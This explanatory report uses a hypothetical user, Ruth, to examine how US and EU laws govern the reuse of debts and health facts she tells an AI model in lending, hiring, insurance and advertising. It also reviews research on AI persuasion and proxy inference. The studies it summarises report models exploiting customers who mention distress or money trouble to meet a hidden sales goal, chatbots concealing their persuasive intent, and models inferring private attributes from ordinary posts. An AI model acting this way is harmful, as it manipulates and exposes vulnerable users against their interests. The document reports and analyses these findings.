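Ruth's debts and panic attacks fall outside GINA, but other laws already limit what lenders, insurers and employers may learn about her and use. Lawmakers wrote most of these laws with credit bureaus, medical examinations and application forms in mind. Whether they protect what she told an assistant often depends on whether the assistant, its provider or a data broker passed it on.

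### Lending in the United States

The Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates companies that compile files on people and sell them to decision-makers. Most of its rules concern "consumer reports". The U.S. Code defines these as communications by a consumer reporting agency that bear on someone's creditworthiness, character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of living, and that serve as a factor in decisions about credit, insurance or jobs. An account of Ruth's betting would easily fit this definition if the company supplying it were a consumer reporting agency.

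A company is an agency if it regularly assembles or evaluates information about consumers, usually for a fee, to supply such reports to others. An assistant that keeps notes to help Ruth does not meet this test. A provider that sold lenders a score of each user's financial self-control almost certainly would, and one that charged lenders to confirm that a user had made no betting payments probably would too.

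The provider might invoke an exclusion for reports that contain only a company's own "transactions or experiences" with the consumer. It lets a shop tell a lender that Ruth pays her bills late. The provider could argue that a year of conversations is its own experience with her, but that argument would be much weaker for payment records it had imported from her bank.

If the provider is an agency, it may supply reports only for the purposes listed in the U.S. Code's *Permissible purposes of consumer reports*, such as a credit application, underwriting or hiring. The recipient may not use the report for anything else. An agency may generally include medical information in a report to a lender or employer only if the information is relevant and the consumer has given specific written consent describing its intended use. For a report to an insurer, the agency needs only the consumer's ordinary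 consent to include medical information.

Medical debts are an exception. An agency may report the amount owed and the status of the account if it hides the other details or replaces them with codes. The Act does not extend this exception to other debts, such as Ruth's betting debts.

Medical information includes anything from a health care provider or the consumer that relates to past, present or future physical, mental or behavioural health. So what Ruth types about her panic attacks counts, even without a diagnosis. Her inherited risk of Huntington's probably counts too, as information about her future health. A gambling addiction arguably also counts, although a list of payments to betting sites may only be financial data.

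The same section of the U.S. Code also bars lenders from obtaining or using medical information to decide whether someone is eligible for credit, except where regulators allow it. For example, a lender may consider an unpaid hospital bill if it treats the bill no worse than any other debt. The ban is more useful against leaks than the rules on reports, because it applies even when no reporting agency is involved. If Ruth's assistant mentions her panic attacks in a loan application, there is no consumer report, but the lender still may not count the attacks against her.

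Medical information also has more protection within a corporate group. Companies under common ownership can share their own experiences with a customer without creating a consumer report, and can share other information if the customer has had a chance to object. These exceptions generally do not cover medical information, so if an AI provider bought a lender, it could tell the lender about Ruth's betting debts much more easily than about her panic attacks.

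### Lending in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), whose text Lawplayer reproduces, limits creditworthiness checks to necessary and proportionate information about income, expenses and other economic circumstances. Lenders may not use data from social networks or the special categories in EU data protection law, which include health, genetic data, religion and sexual orientation. The directive has applied since 20 November 2026, but it takes effect through national laws, and Radar Digital's *BNPL in the EU* (2026) reported two days later that implementation still varied between countries.

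The ban on using social networks as a source may not help Ruth, because an AI assistant is not obviously a social network. The ban on health data does help her, because it applies whether the lender heard about her panic attacks from a broker, her assistant or Ruth herself. A lender should have information about her debts. It could probably also consider her payments to betting sites, since they are expenses, but a note that she has a gambling addiction would be health data.

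The directive also makes it safer for an agent to leave information out. A lender may not cancel a loan or worsen its terms because it assessed the borrower incorrectly, unless the borrower knowingly withheld or falsified information that belonged in the assessment. Health data does not belong there, so Ruth's assistant could safely omit her illness, but not the $11,000.

Under one provision, when a lender requires insurance with a loan, the insurer may not use a past cancer diagnosis after a period that each country sets, at most 15 years from the end of treatment. An assistant applying this rule would have to know when the treatment ended as well as the diagnosis.

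### Hiring

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) restricts medical questions differently at each stage of employment. Before making an offer, an employer may ask whether an applicant can do the job but not whether the applicant has a disability. After making an offer, it may ask medical questions or require an examination if it does the same for everyone entering that kind of job. Once the person starts work, it may ask only if the question is job-related and necessary to the business.

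Employers must keep what they learn this way in separate, confidential medical files. They may tell a supervisor about work restrictions or adjustments an employee needs, and may inform first-aid staff and government investigators where necessary. A manager could learn that Ruth needs a break after difficult meetings without seeing the rest of her medical record.

This protection is weak when an agent volunteers information. In *EEOC v. Thrivent Financial* (2012), a federal appeals court held that the duty of confidentiality covers only what employers learn through medical questions and examinations. After a worker missed a day, his manager asked what was going on, and he described his migraines. The company later mentioned the migraines to someone checking his references, and the court found no violation. If Ruth's assistant mentions her panic attacks in a cover letter, the employer may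 not have to keep them confidential, although it still must not discriminate against her if they amount to a disability.

The ADA also expressly excludes compulsive gambling from its definition of disability, so an employer could reject Ruth because of a gambling addiction without violating the Act.

If an employer buys a consumer report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act applies as well. The employer must usually disclose this to the applicant in a separate document and get written permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, it must normally provide a copy and a description of the applicant's rights. Ruth could then find out that the employer knew about her betting debts. But the permission requirement gives her little protection if she may lose the job by refusing.

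### Insurance and the General Motors case

A 2021 Colorado law limits how insurers use external consumer data, which is outside information that supplements traditional underwriting, such as credit scores, purchasing habits and social media activity. The term would also cover facts that an insurer bought from an assistant's provider. The law lets insurers use this data, and models built on it, but not in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability or several other protected traits. Discrimination is unfair only if it harms a group more than the data's link to insurance losses would justify. A life insurer could therefore charge Ruth more because of her betting if gamblers died younger and the practice did not unfairly harm a protected group.

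General Motors' sale of driving data shows how information from an everyday product can reach an insurer. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the carmaker used a misleading sign-up process for its OnStar connected service and for Smart Driver, a feature that recorded drivers' precise locations and behaviour such as hard braking. The FTC also alleged that General Motors collected this data from millions of vehicles and sold it without properly telling drivers or getting their consent. Some of the data went to consumer reporting agencies for insurance purposes.

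The final order bars General Motors from giving this data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. For 20 years, the company must also get express consent, with some exceptions, before it collects, uses or shares data from connected vehicles, and must let people request copies of their data and its deletion. The FTC (2026) wrote to commenters that General Motors must delete data it had collected without consent and ask past recipients to do the same.

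The order bans sharing with these agencies for the first five years, even if the driver consents. After that, sharing may resume with consent. The order does not bind the insurers. The case rests on deception and missing consent, so it does not establish that insurers should never use driving data to price policies.

An AI provider that secretly sold Ruth's health conversations would risk a similar case. If the provider described the sale clearly and Ruth agreed to it in exchange for a cheaper subscription, the General Motors case would be a much weaker precedent.

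### The Warren–Scanlon bill

US health privacy rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) bind health care providers, health plans and their contractors, and generally do not cover what someone types into a consumer chatbot. Members of Congress have proposed two bills that would regulate the sale of health data, including data that people enter into AI systems. Representative Mary Gay Scanlon introduced the *Health and Location Data Protection Act of 2026* (2026) in the House in June, and Senator Elizabeth Warren introduced a bill with the same title in the Senate in July. Both bills went to committee.

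The House text would bar data brokers from selling or sharing health and location data, and bar anyone else from supplying it to them. Health data includes searches for health information, "prompts or other information entered into an artificial intelligence system", and physical or mental conditions, whether stated or inferred. This definition would cover Ruth's panic attacks, her questions about Huntington's, and her father's diagnosis. Individuals could sue, and penalties could reach 15% of the annual revenue of the violator's ultimate parent company.

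The bill leaves a large gap, however, because it appears to let an assistant's provider sell Ruth's prompts directly to a lender or insurer. It defines a data broker as a company that sells data it did not collect directly from the people concerned. The provider collects the prompts from Ruth herself, and a lender or insurer buying them for its own decisions is not normally a broker either. The bill is therefore narrower than the ban on sales by AI companies described in the headline of 9to5Mac's *Law proposed to ban AI companies from selling your health data*.

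The bill also permits disclosures that a person has validly authorised, so an insurer could offer Ruth a discount for signing an authorisation. Her debts are not health data, although the FTC could add categories of data that reveal someone's health.

### Automated decisions in Colorado and California

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required companies to manage the risk of discrimination by automated systems, but the state repealed it before it took effect. Under the replacement, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, companies must tell people when automated technology materially influences an important decision, such as one about a loan or a job. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explains that the company must describe the technology's role within 30 days of a bad outcome. The person can then correct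 inaccurate data and ask for human review, to the extent commercially reasonable.

This would help if Ruth's assistant mistook a relative's betting on a joint account for hers and the error reached a lender. She could correct the record of who made the payments, but not the resulting "problem gambler" score, because the law excludes opinions, predictions and scores from correction. Insurers that follow Colorado's 2021 law are generally exempt from these duties.

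The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but enforcement may come later. After Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the 2024 Act, a federal court barred the attorney general from pursuing violations of that Act or of any replacement passed in the same session. The order covers all violations up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was still suspended in October. The attorney general's office also plans to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, according to Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a submission from the US Chamber of Commerce.

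California's rules start on the same day. They apply only to larger businesses and those that handle a lot of personal data, and only when software makes a decision without meaningful human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). They cover lending and hiring but not insurance. People can ask how the software used their information to produce its output, and Ruth might learn this way that a lender had her conversations. Neither state's rules forbid a lender to use any particular fact.

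Other states have focused on who makes the decision. Georgia's new health insurance law, for instance, requires a human review before an AI system can refuse coverage for treatment, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* (2026). A human reviewer can still misuse a leaked fact.

### European rules on changing purpose

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits reuse in lending, insurance and hiring. An organisation may collect personal data only for specified purposes and may not later process it in ways incompatible with them. To judge compatibility, it must consider the link between the old and new purposes, the setting in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the consequences for the person and any safeguards. A provider that used Ruth's conversations about betting to set her interest rate would struggle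 to show compatibility on almost every factor, because she disclosed her losses to get help and the consequence would be a more expensive loan.

The principle covers debts as well as health, so it applies to more of Ruth's information than any of the US rules. But an organisation can use data for an incompatible purpose if the person consents. The principle also fits poorly when Ruth's own assistant reveals too much, because the assistant holds her data partly to write to lenders on her behalf. A separate duty to process no more data than the purpose requires suits that case better.

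Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that score people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to harmful treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour, or that occurs in a context unrelated to the one the data came from. The condition about unrelated contexts closely resembles contextual integrity. The ban applies to companies as well as governments.

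The European Commission's guidelines give an example close to Ruth's case. An insurer obtains spending data from a bank, and an AI system uses it to recommend refusing life insurance or raising the premium, although the data is irrelevant to eligibility. The outcome is harder to predict for a loan, because a lender would argue that betting is related to repayment. A single leak in a cover letter would probably not count as social scoring, since no system has evaluated Ruth over time.

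The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems cover AI that companies use to select job applicants, judge creditworthiness, or price life and health insurance. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It postponed the duties for these uses to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. itcko's *EU AI Omnibus* lists the social scoring ban among the provisions that are not delayed. The duties concern matters such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, so they may expose misuse of an agent's memory, but they do not specify which facts are off limits.

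### Reasons to allow some reuse

Strict separation would sometimes hurt the people it is meant to protect. Ruth may want her employer to know about her panic attacks so that it can adjust her work, and the ADA generally requires employers to accommodate only limitations they know about. An assistant that could never mention the attacks to an employer could not help her write a request for accommodation. The fact and the recipient are the same as in the cover letter example, but here she has a reason to disclose the attacks.

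Fraud checks also depend on comparing information from different sources. A bank may need a customer's location or past transactions to notice that someone else is applying for credit in her name. Colorado's new law excludes certain uses of automated technology for fraud prevention and identity checks, and the AI Act does not classify fraud detection as high-risk credit scoring. But a lender could abuse a broad exception by labelling Ruth's betting a fraud signal and using it to refuse her loan. A safer exception would allow the data only for confirming identity or detecting deception.

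Two trade groups, one for insurers and one for consumer data companies, raised the objection about better offers in the General Motors case. They told the FTC that the five-year ban would harm consumers, limit competition in insurance based on driving behaviour, and burden smaller insurers. The FTC answered that drivers could still send their data directly to an insurer through an app or a device in the car. Drivers can therefore get the discount without their data being sold secretly, although this does not prevent unravelling.

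Separating everything would also undermine responsible lending. The EU directive requires lenders to assess applicants in the applicants' own interest and lend only when repayment is likely. A lender cannot make that assessment properly if Ruth's assistant hides her existing debts, but it does not need to know about her father or her panic attacks.

The table shows how far each rule would reach facts that Ruth told her assistant.

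| Rule | Decision-maker bound | Data covered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Credit Reporting Act: reports | Consumer reporting agencies and recipients of their reports | Reports for credit, insurance or hiring, with extra limits on medical information | Providers that are not agencies, and anything Ruth's own assistant volunteers |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act: creditors | Lenders | Medical information, including what came from Ruth | Betting debts |
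| EU Consumer Credit Directive | Lenders in the EU | Health and other sensitive categories, and social network data | Betting payments, which are ordinary expenses |
| Americans with Disabilities Act | Employers with at least 15 employees | Disabilities and answers to medical questions | Volunteered facts may not be confidential, and compulsive gambling is not a disability |
| Colorado's 2021 insurance law | Insurers in Colorado | Outside data added to underwriting | Allows use unless it unfairly harms a protected group |
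| FTC order | General Motors | Driving behaviour and location | Other companies, and data that drivers send to insurers themselves |
| Warren–Scanlon bill (not enacted) | Data brokers and anyone who supplies them | Health data, including AI prompts, and location | Direct sales from an AI provider to a lender or insurer, and most financial data |
| Colorado's 2026 automated decision law | Lenders, employers and other users of automated technology | Personal data that the technology uses | Requires notice, correction and review but bans no facts, and largely exempts insurers |
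| California's automated decision rules | Larger or data-heavy businesses that leave decisions to software | Personal data that the software uses | Insurance, and decisions with meaningful human involvement |
| GDPR purpose limitation | Organisations that process personal data | All personal data | Reuse with consent or for a compatible purpose |
| AI Act ban on social scoring | Companies and public bodies that supply or use scoring systems | Social behaviour and personal characteristics, evaluated over time | Single leaks, and uses that a lender can present as related |

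## Persuasion and advertising that draw on known weaknesses

If a lender misuses what Ruth told her assistant, it does so when deciding on her application. She learns the outcome, and she or a regulator can ask what went into it. Persuasion often involves no decision that anyone could question in this way. If she asks for help choosing a birthday present and a betting offer appears beside the suggestions, she hasn't applied for anything or been refused. If she opens the betting site two days later, she may well think it was her own idea.

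The assistant can also use what it knows about Ruth's betting to help her, for example by suggesting software that blocks gambling sites or leaving a casino hotel off a list of weekend trips. An employer doesn't need to know about the betting, but an assistant that forgot it would serve her worse. A firewall for persuasion therefore has to distinguish uses that help Ruth from uses that help someone paying to reach her.

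One way to distinguish persuasion from manipulation is by method. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines rational persuasion as giving people facts and reasons they can examine, and manipulation as getting around their ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias. By that definition, a truthful betting offer timed for Ruth's worst evening of the month could still be manipulative.

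### Whether personal information makes AI more persuasive

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that participants came to agree more with their opponent were 81% higher than when the opponent was a person who didn't have them.

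That figure combines the effects of the personal details and of debating GPT-4. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the details isolates their effect, and the paper originally reported a significant difference. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) then disclosed a calculation error. The odds were 49% higher with the details, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 3% lower to 128% higher, so the experiment can't rule out that they made no difference.

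A much larger study found that personalisation had a small effect. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 models tried to change the minds of 76,977 UK adults on political issues. Some models received the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it, and some were trained using that information plus details such as age and party. Personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 percentage points on average, and no personalisation method added more than one point. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence had a larger effect, raising the total shift from 8.3 points to 10.6.

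Persuasion may work differently on purchases than on political opinions. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people to rank three comparably good stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a particular ranking, and rank them again. For half the participants, the AI tailored its arguments to their demographics and values but kept the same recommendation and evidence. Tailoring raised the share who reconsidered from 35% to 59% and doubled the odds of a larger move towards the AI's ranking. Participants who received tailored arguments noticed that the AI had influenced them more but did not rate it as more correct or trustworthy, so a provider that monitored only users' trust would miss the effect.

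*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) found the opposite in an experiment with 407 people and an invented plan for flood barriers. An assistant that explained its arguments through the participant's job or hobbies was less persuasive than one that did not. The results may differ because the two experiments used personal information differently. An analogy from someone's hobby adds nothing to the case for a flood barrier, whereas a person's values affect which investment suits her. Ruth's debts and fears likewise affect what she might buy.

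Chatbot memory has had little measured effect so far. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk with a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. Participants whose chatbot remembered earlier sessions felt no closer to it than the others, and were no more likely to accept impossible suggestions in a test task. Exploratory analyses suggested that they accepted slightly more of the plausible suggestions, and that the number of personal facts they revealed grew faster. If the finding about personal facts holds up, memory helps a provider learn more about its users.

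### Distress and money trouble

Very few experiments concern emotional states. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) secretly gave a chatbot the heart rate and pupil size of people who were arguing with it in a virtual reality headset. The 24 participants rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had this data than when it did not. Across the whole study, people moved towards its position in 53% of conversations with the data and 26% without.

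The sample is small, and the chatbot with the data also had instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone, so the instructions may account for part of the effect. The difference in ratings shrank to 0.33 points after the researchers told participants about the sensing, but they always did so halfway through, so fatigue or familiarity could also have caused the drop.

An assistant with something to sell may also pick out vulnerable customers without being told to. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) gave 15 models a sales goal from the business operating them and compared their replies to customers who mentioned distress or money trouble with their replies to matched customers who didn't. All but one followed the goal. Nine open-source models pushed it in 54% of replies, compared with 14% when they hadn't been given it, and a mention of distress raised the rate of exploitation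 by 6.7 percentage points. In a version of the test with an incentive, distress raised that rate by 11.6 points and money trouble by 15.8.

The newest Gemini model in the test had even larger effects, about 20 points for each. But GPT-6.1 Sol hardly ever pushed the goal, and GPT-5.4 mini targeted customers with money trouble less than others. Such large differences suggest developers can prevent this behaviour. The study measured what the assistants wrote, so it doesn't show how many customers would have bought anything.

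An assistant can also fail a distressed user when nobody has given it a sales goal, and a ban on advertising would not prevent this. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) describes 900 test sessions in which a user in distress asked Claude, GPT or Grok to recommend a luxury good. In one recurring pattern, the model agreed that the world judges people by status and then helped in detail with the purchase it had just discouraged.

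### Sponsored recommendations

The clearest evidence about selling comes from an experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), in which 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book to receive. A fifth of the books, selected at random, were sponsored, so about 20% of readers would have picked a sponsored book by chance.

| How readers found a book | Chose a sponsored book |
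|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but neutrally described | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% |

The small drop after the warning and labels could be due to chance. When the chatbot hid its intent, readers identified the promoted books with less than 10% accuracy. The chatbots relied heavily on disparaging the other books. Readers were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot tailored its pitch to them, but the researchers did not vary the tailoring, so it may not have been the cause.

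None of these experiments gave an AI a year of someone's conversations about illness and debt and then had it sell them something harmful. Ethics rules would forbid such an experiment. Average effects are also a poor guide to the effect on the people most at risk. If personal information moved 2% of people by 20 points and the rest not at all, the average would be 0.4 points, almost exactly what Hackenburg and colleagues found.

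The experiments also miss much of what advertising does, which is to choose who sees an offer and when. A betting advertisement doesn't need clever wording if it reaches Ruth the day before payday. Random assignment makes these experiments reliable but removes that choice. Advertising companies' records could show how much the choice matters.

### What Meta and OpenAI allow

*People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) points out that Meta already uses conversations with its AI to target advertising. When Meta announced this in October 2025, it gave the example of someone who chats about hiking and later sees advertisements for hiking boots. It excluded conversations about topics such as health, religion, political views, sexual orientation, ethnic origin and trade union membership.

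In 2024 OpenAI was not interested in putting advertisements in ChatGPT, according to Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* (2024). It began piloting them in January 2026, and within six weeks the pilot had reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised revenue (*Just Ask for a Table*, 2026). OpenAI promised to label the advertisements and keep them separate from answers, keep conversations private from advertisers, and let users turn personalisation off. It also ruled out advertisements for users under 18 and near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics.

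Judging by the book experiment, keeping advertisements out of answers is the most valuable of these promises. A chatbot that argued for the sponsored books changed many choices, while placement alone changed few. The rule about sensitive topics is weaker because it depends on the conversation in which the advertisement appears, and OpenAI said early in the pilot that it could also use past chats to choose advertisements. The rule would keep a betting offer away from a conversation about panic attacks, but it does not clearly stop an old conversation about money from influencing which advertisements Ruth sees while she shops.

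Neither company named debt, gambling or grief among its examples. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), four workshop participants examined an imaginary ad-funded chatbot and raised this problem, giving the example of casino promotions for people who had disclosed a gambling problem.

### The European ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

The EU's AI Act, which bans social scoring, also bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerabilities. The ban applies only if all of these conditions hold:

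- the vulnerability is due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation
- the system has the aim or the effect of materially distorting the person's behaviour
- the distortion causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

Ruth would not have to prove that anyone meant to exploit her, because the effect is enough. But she might fail the first condition. Her panic attacks or gambling could amount to a disability. Her debts are an economic situation, but the Act's preamble gives extreme poverty as its example, and Ruth has a steady job. The list does not include grief or loneliness.

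A related ban on subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques protects everyone, but it has a similar harm threshold. The law's preamble counts harm to one person that builds up over time, so a year of losses could qualify. But a system that cost each of a million people a few euros might fall below the threshold. Akbulut and colleagues chose a lower threshold for their manipulation tests, partly because small harms to individuals can add up to a large harm to society. The preamble also allows ordinary advertising that complies with the law.

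### Utah's law and the People-First Chatbot Bill

Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots requires suppliers to disclose any advertising in a conversation and forbids them to sell or share users' identifiable health information, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation Chart* (2026). The statute also bars suppliers from using what someone types to select or tailor an advertisement, unless it is for the chatbot itself. This restriction matters more than the disclosure rule, because the labels in the book experiment had little effect. But the law covers chatbots that offer something like therapy, so it probably doesn't apply to a general assistant, even if Ruth talks to it about panic attacks every week.

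Three advocacy groups, the Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and Fairplay, published the People-First Chatbot Bill in January 2026 as a model for legislators. It covers all chatbots and users of any age.

Its advertising clause resembles Utah's. A provider may not process a user's chat log to decide whether to show an advertisement, which product to advertise, or how to customise the presentation. The clause has no exception for consent, so the provider couldn't offer Ruth a cheaper subscription in exchange for her permission. One flaw is that the bill defines an advertisement as something displayed in exchange for money or other value, so a provider that used Ruth's loneliness to sell her its own premium plan might not break the clause. Another is that the ban apparently also stops the provider from using Ruth's disclosures to avoid showing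 her a casino promotion, since that would mean using the chat log to decide whether to show an advertisement.

The profiling clause forbids a provider from classifying someone's personality or behaviour beyond what it needs to fulfil an express request, and from using the classification for anything else. If Ruth asked for help understanding her betting, the assistant could identify a pattern of gambling before payday, but could not use that pattern when she later asked about holidays. The definition of profiling excludes processing for user safety, but the advertising clause has no such exception.

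The clause on outside data covers personal data that did not come from what the user gave the chatbot. A provider may use such data to shape a reply only if an express request makes it necessary and the user has affirmatively consented, in response to a separate notice that makes refusing as easy as agreeing. Purchase records from a data broker could not shape Ruth's shopping advice without her knowledge. But the clause does not cover what she typed last winter. The bill therefore restricts the use of data from outside the chatbot but does not keep information from one conversation out of another, except where the profiling clause applies.

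The bill also forbids selling chat logs, and its definition of selling includes charging a third party for the *use* of data. Charging an advertiser to reach people with gambling debts would probably count as a sale, even if the advertiser never saw a name. A user injured by a breach of these clauses could recover $5,000 per violation or her actual losses, whichever is higher.

New Jersey legislators are at an early stage of considering A5607, a bill based on the model. According to EPIC, the bill includes limits on targeted advertising and profiling, and an Assembly committee voted to advance it on 19 October 2026.

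Most enacted laws have other aims. In August, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) listed 16 state chatbot laws, some from 2025. Utah's is the only one it marks as specifically addressing both advertising within conversations and sharing chat logs for advertising. In 2026, some states did bar targeted commercial advertising to teenagers, according to Inside Privacy's *state and federal developments in minors privacy in 2026* (2026), though the laws differ in scope.

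The two most prominent laws of the autumn also protect minors. New York's law, signed in October, bans 12 categories of unsafe chatbot features for children (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). California's SB 1119 requires operators either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). Ruth, who is 36, would benefit only if her provider chose to protect everyone rather than check ages.

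### A duty of loyalty

The casino promotion shows a problem with rules about data, because the provider would consult the same fact about Ruth to show her the advertisement or to withhold it. Whether the use meets a duty of loyalty depends instead on whose interests it serves.

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, argued in 2016 that companies holding intimate data about their users should be "information fiduciaries". Doctors and lawyers are fiduciaries, with a legal duty to act for clients who depend on them and can't easily check their work. Balkin would give online companies similar but lighter duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. In 2021 the legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed a broader rule that would bar companies from handling data or designing products in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. Under either proposal,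 Ruth's assistant could use what it knows about her gambling to hide the casino promotion, but not to target her with it.

Lina Khan and David Pozen, also law professors, criticized Balkin's idea in 2019. They argued that directors of US companies already owe loyalty to shareholders, and that a company that earns its money from targeted advertising could not also be loyal to its users. They also feared that the idea would distract lawmakers from stronger remedies, such as breaking up dominant companies. Balkin replied that a company's duty to its shareholders does not allow it to break the law, so a legal duty to users would take priority.

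His reply deals with the conflict between duties, but leaves the commercial incentive in place. It also doesn't settle what loyalty requires in ordinary cases, such as whether an assistant is disloyal if it recommends the credit card that is cheapest for Ruth and earns a commission on it. A specific ban is easier to follow and enforce than a duty of loyalty. Lawmakers could combine the two, with bans on practices such as selling chat logs and a duty of loyalty for situations that nobody foresaw.

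### Free speech and the cost of free assistants

In the United States, limits on advertising must also comply with the First Amendment. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that barred pharmacies from selling records of doctors' prescriptions for marketing and barred drug companies from using the records for that purpose. The Court objected that the law singled out marketing while allowing many other uses of the same records. The People-First bill's advertising clause, taken alone, has the same weakness.

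The Court added that a law allowing disclosure in only a few narrow circumstances would be a different case, and gave the federal health privacy rules as an example. The bill's wider limits on profiling, outside data and sales may therefore make it easier to defend. Balkin answers that the law has long restricted what professionals do with information clients confide in them, and that a person who describes her debts to an assistant is in a similar position. For this argument to succeed, courts would have to accept that the assistant's provider resembles a professional adviser.

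The business objection is that advertising pays for access for people who can't afford a subscription. Someone with gambling debts may well be one of them, and she would lose the assistant's help if a ban ended free access. But a ban on using memory to choose advertisements is much narrower than a ban on advertising. If Ruth asks about running shoes, a provider can show her an advertisement for them without using anything she said last winter. The People-First bill would forbid even that, since her question is part of the chat log. A narrower rule could let providers match advertisements to the current request but not use stored conversations or inferences to choose them. It would need an exception for requests that themselves reveal a weakness, such as a question about how to win back $11,000.

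## How blocked facts return through correlated data, and how to test for it

A lender can obey a ban on considering gambling problems and still charge a borrower more because she has one. Suppose it deletes the entry "gambling problem" from every application but keeps the applicants' bank transactions. If people with gambling problems often spend money late at night, late-night spending can serve as a proxy, which is permitted data that predicts a forbidden fact.

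Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, argue that predictive software will find substitutes for a forbidden fact without anyone intending it. Training the software on past customers strengthens any correlation that improves the forecast, whatever the reason for it. If the forbidden fact helps to predict who will default, data correlated with it will help too, and the model will give that data more weight. Deleting the obvious substitutes shifts the weight to less obvious ones. US banks that once refused to serve mainly Black neighbourhoods often deliberately used neighbourhood as a proxy for race, but a lender with a modern model may not know that it is using a proxy.

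### A worked example

Suppose 50 of 1,000 loan applicants have a gambling problem. The late-night pattern appears in 60% of those 50 people and in 10% of everyone else.

| | Late-night pattern | No pattern | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling problem | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| No gambling problem | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |
| Chance of a gambling problem | 24% | 2% | 5% |

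The 24% is 30 ÷ 125, and the 2% is 20 ÷ 875. Suppose that 20% of applicants with a gambling problem default, compared with 4% of the rest, and that the hour at which people spend doesn't itself affect whether they default. Then 7.8% of applicants with the pattern default, compared with 4.4% of those without it. A model that has no data on gambling will learn this difference, and the lender will charge people with the pattern more. Of the 125 who pay extra, 95 have no gambling problem, and some of them may just work nights. Another 20 people have a gambling problem but pay the lower rate.

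More clues make the guess better. The pattern multiplies the odds of a gambling problem by six (60% ÷ 10%). If a second clue were equally strong, and independent of the first both among people with a gambling problem and among people without one, the chance would be 65% for people who showed both clues. A third such clue would raise it to 92%. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), a paper on lending, distinguishes simple proxies, which are single features, from complex ones, which are combinations. A reviewer who checks features one at a time could miss a complex proxy.

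A variable can disadvantage a group without being a proxy for that group. Prince and Schwarcz imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to tests for BRCA variants, which raise the risk of some cancers. Membership predicts claims because it predicts the variants, so it is a proxy for genetic information. It is probably not a proxy for race, even though African Americans pay the higher price, because it would predict claims just as well in a model that already included race.

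Proxies are most useful to a model when no permitted data captures the same risk more directly. Prince and Schwarcz's clearest example is Huntington's disease, which depends on the gene variant alone. Without test results, an insurer's model could use family history or visits to a support group's website. By contrast, if an employer wants to predict absences and already has good attendance records, its model may gain little by reconstructing Ruth's history of panic attacks. Collecting more data can therefore weaken some proxies, but it also reduces privacy.

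### What language models infer from ordinary text

Much of an assistant's memory is prose rather than structured data like bank transactions, but language models have made clues in it easy to find. In 2024, Staab and colleagues showed that a model could infer people's location, income and education in a single pass over their writing.

*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) traced such inferences to particular posts. The system, which used GPT-4o, guessed eight attributes of invented users, including income, occupation and relationship status. It was right 86.7% of the time, counting any guess compatible with the truth, such as an age range that contained the person's age. For 208 real Reddit users, it got age right in 81% of cases and sex in 89%, but the researchers did not test income or occupation on real people. The posts it cited as evidence typically made up about 3% of a person's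 history. From those posts alone, a model could still infer the attribute 52% of the time, compared with 7.5% from the same number of random posts.

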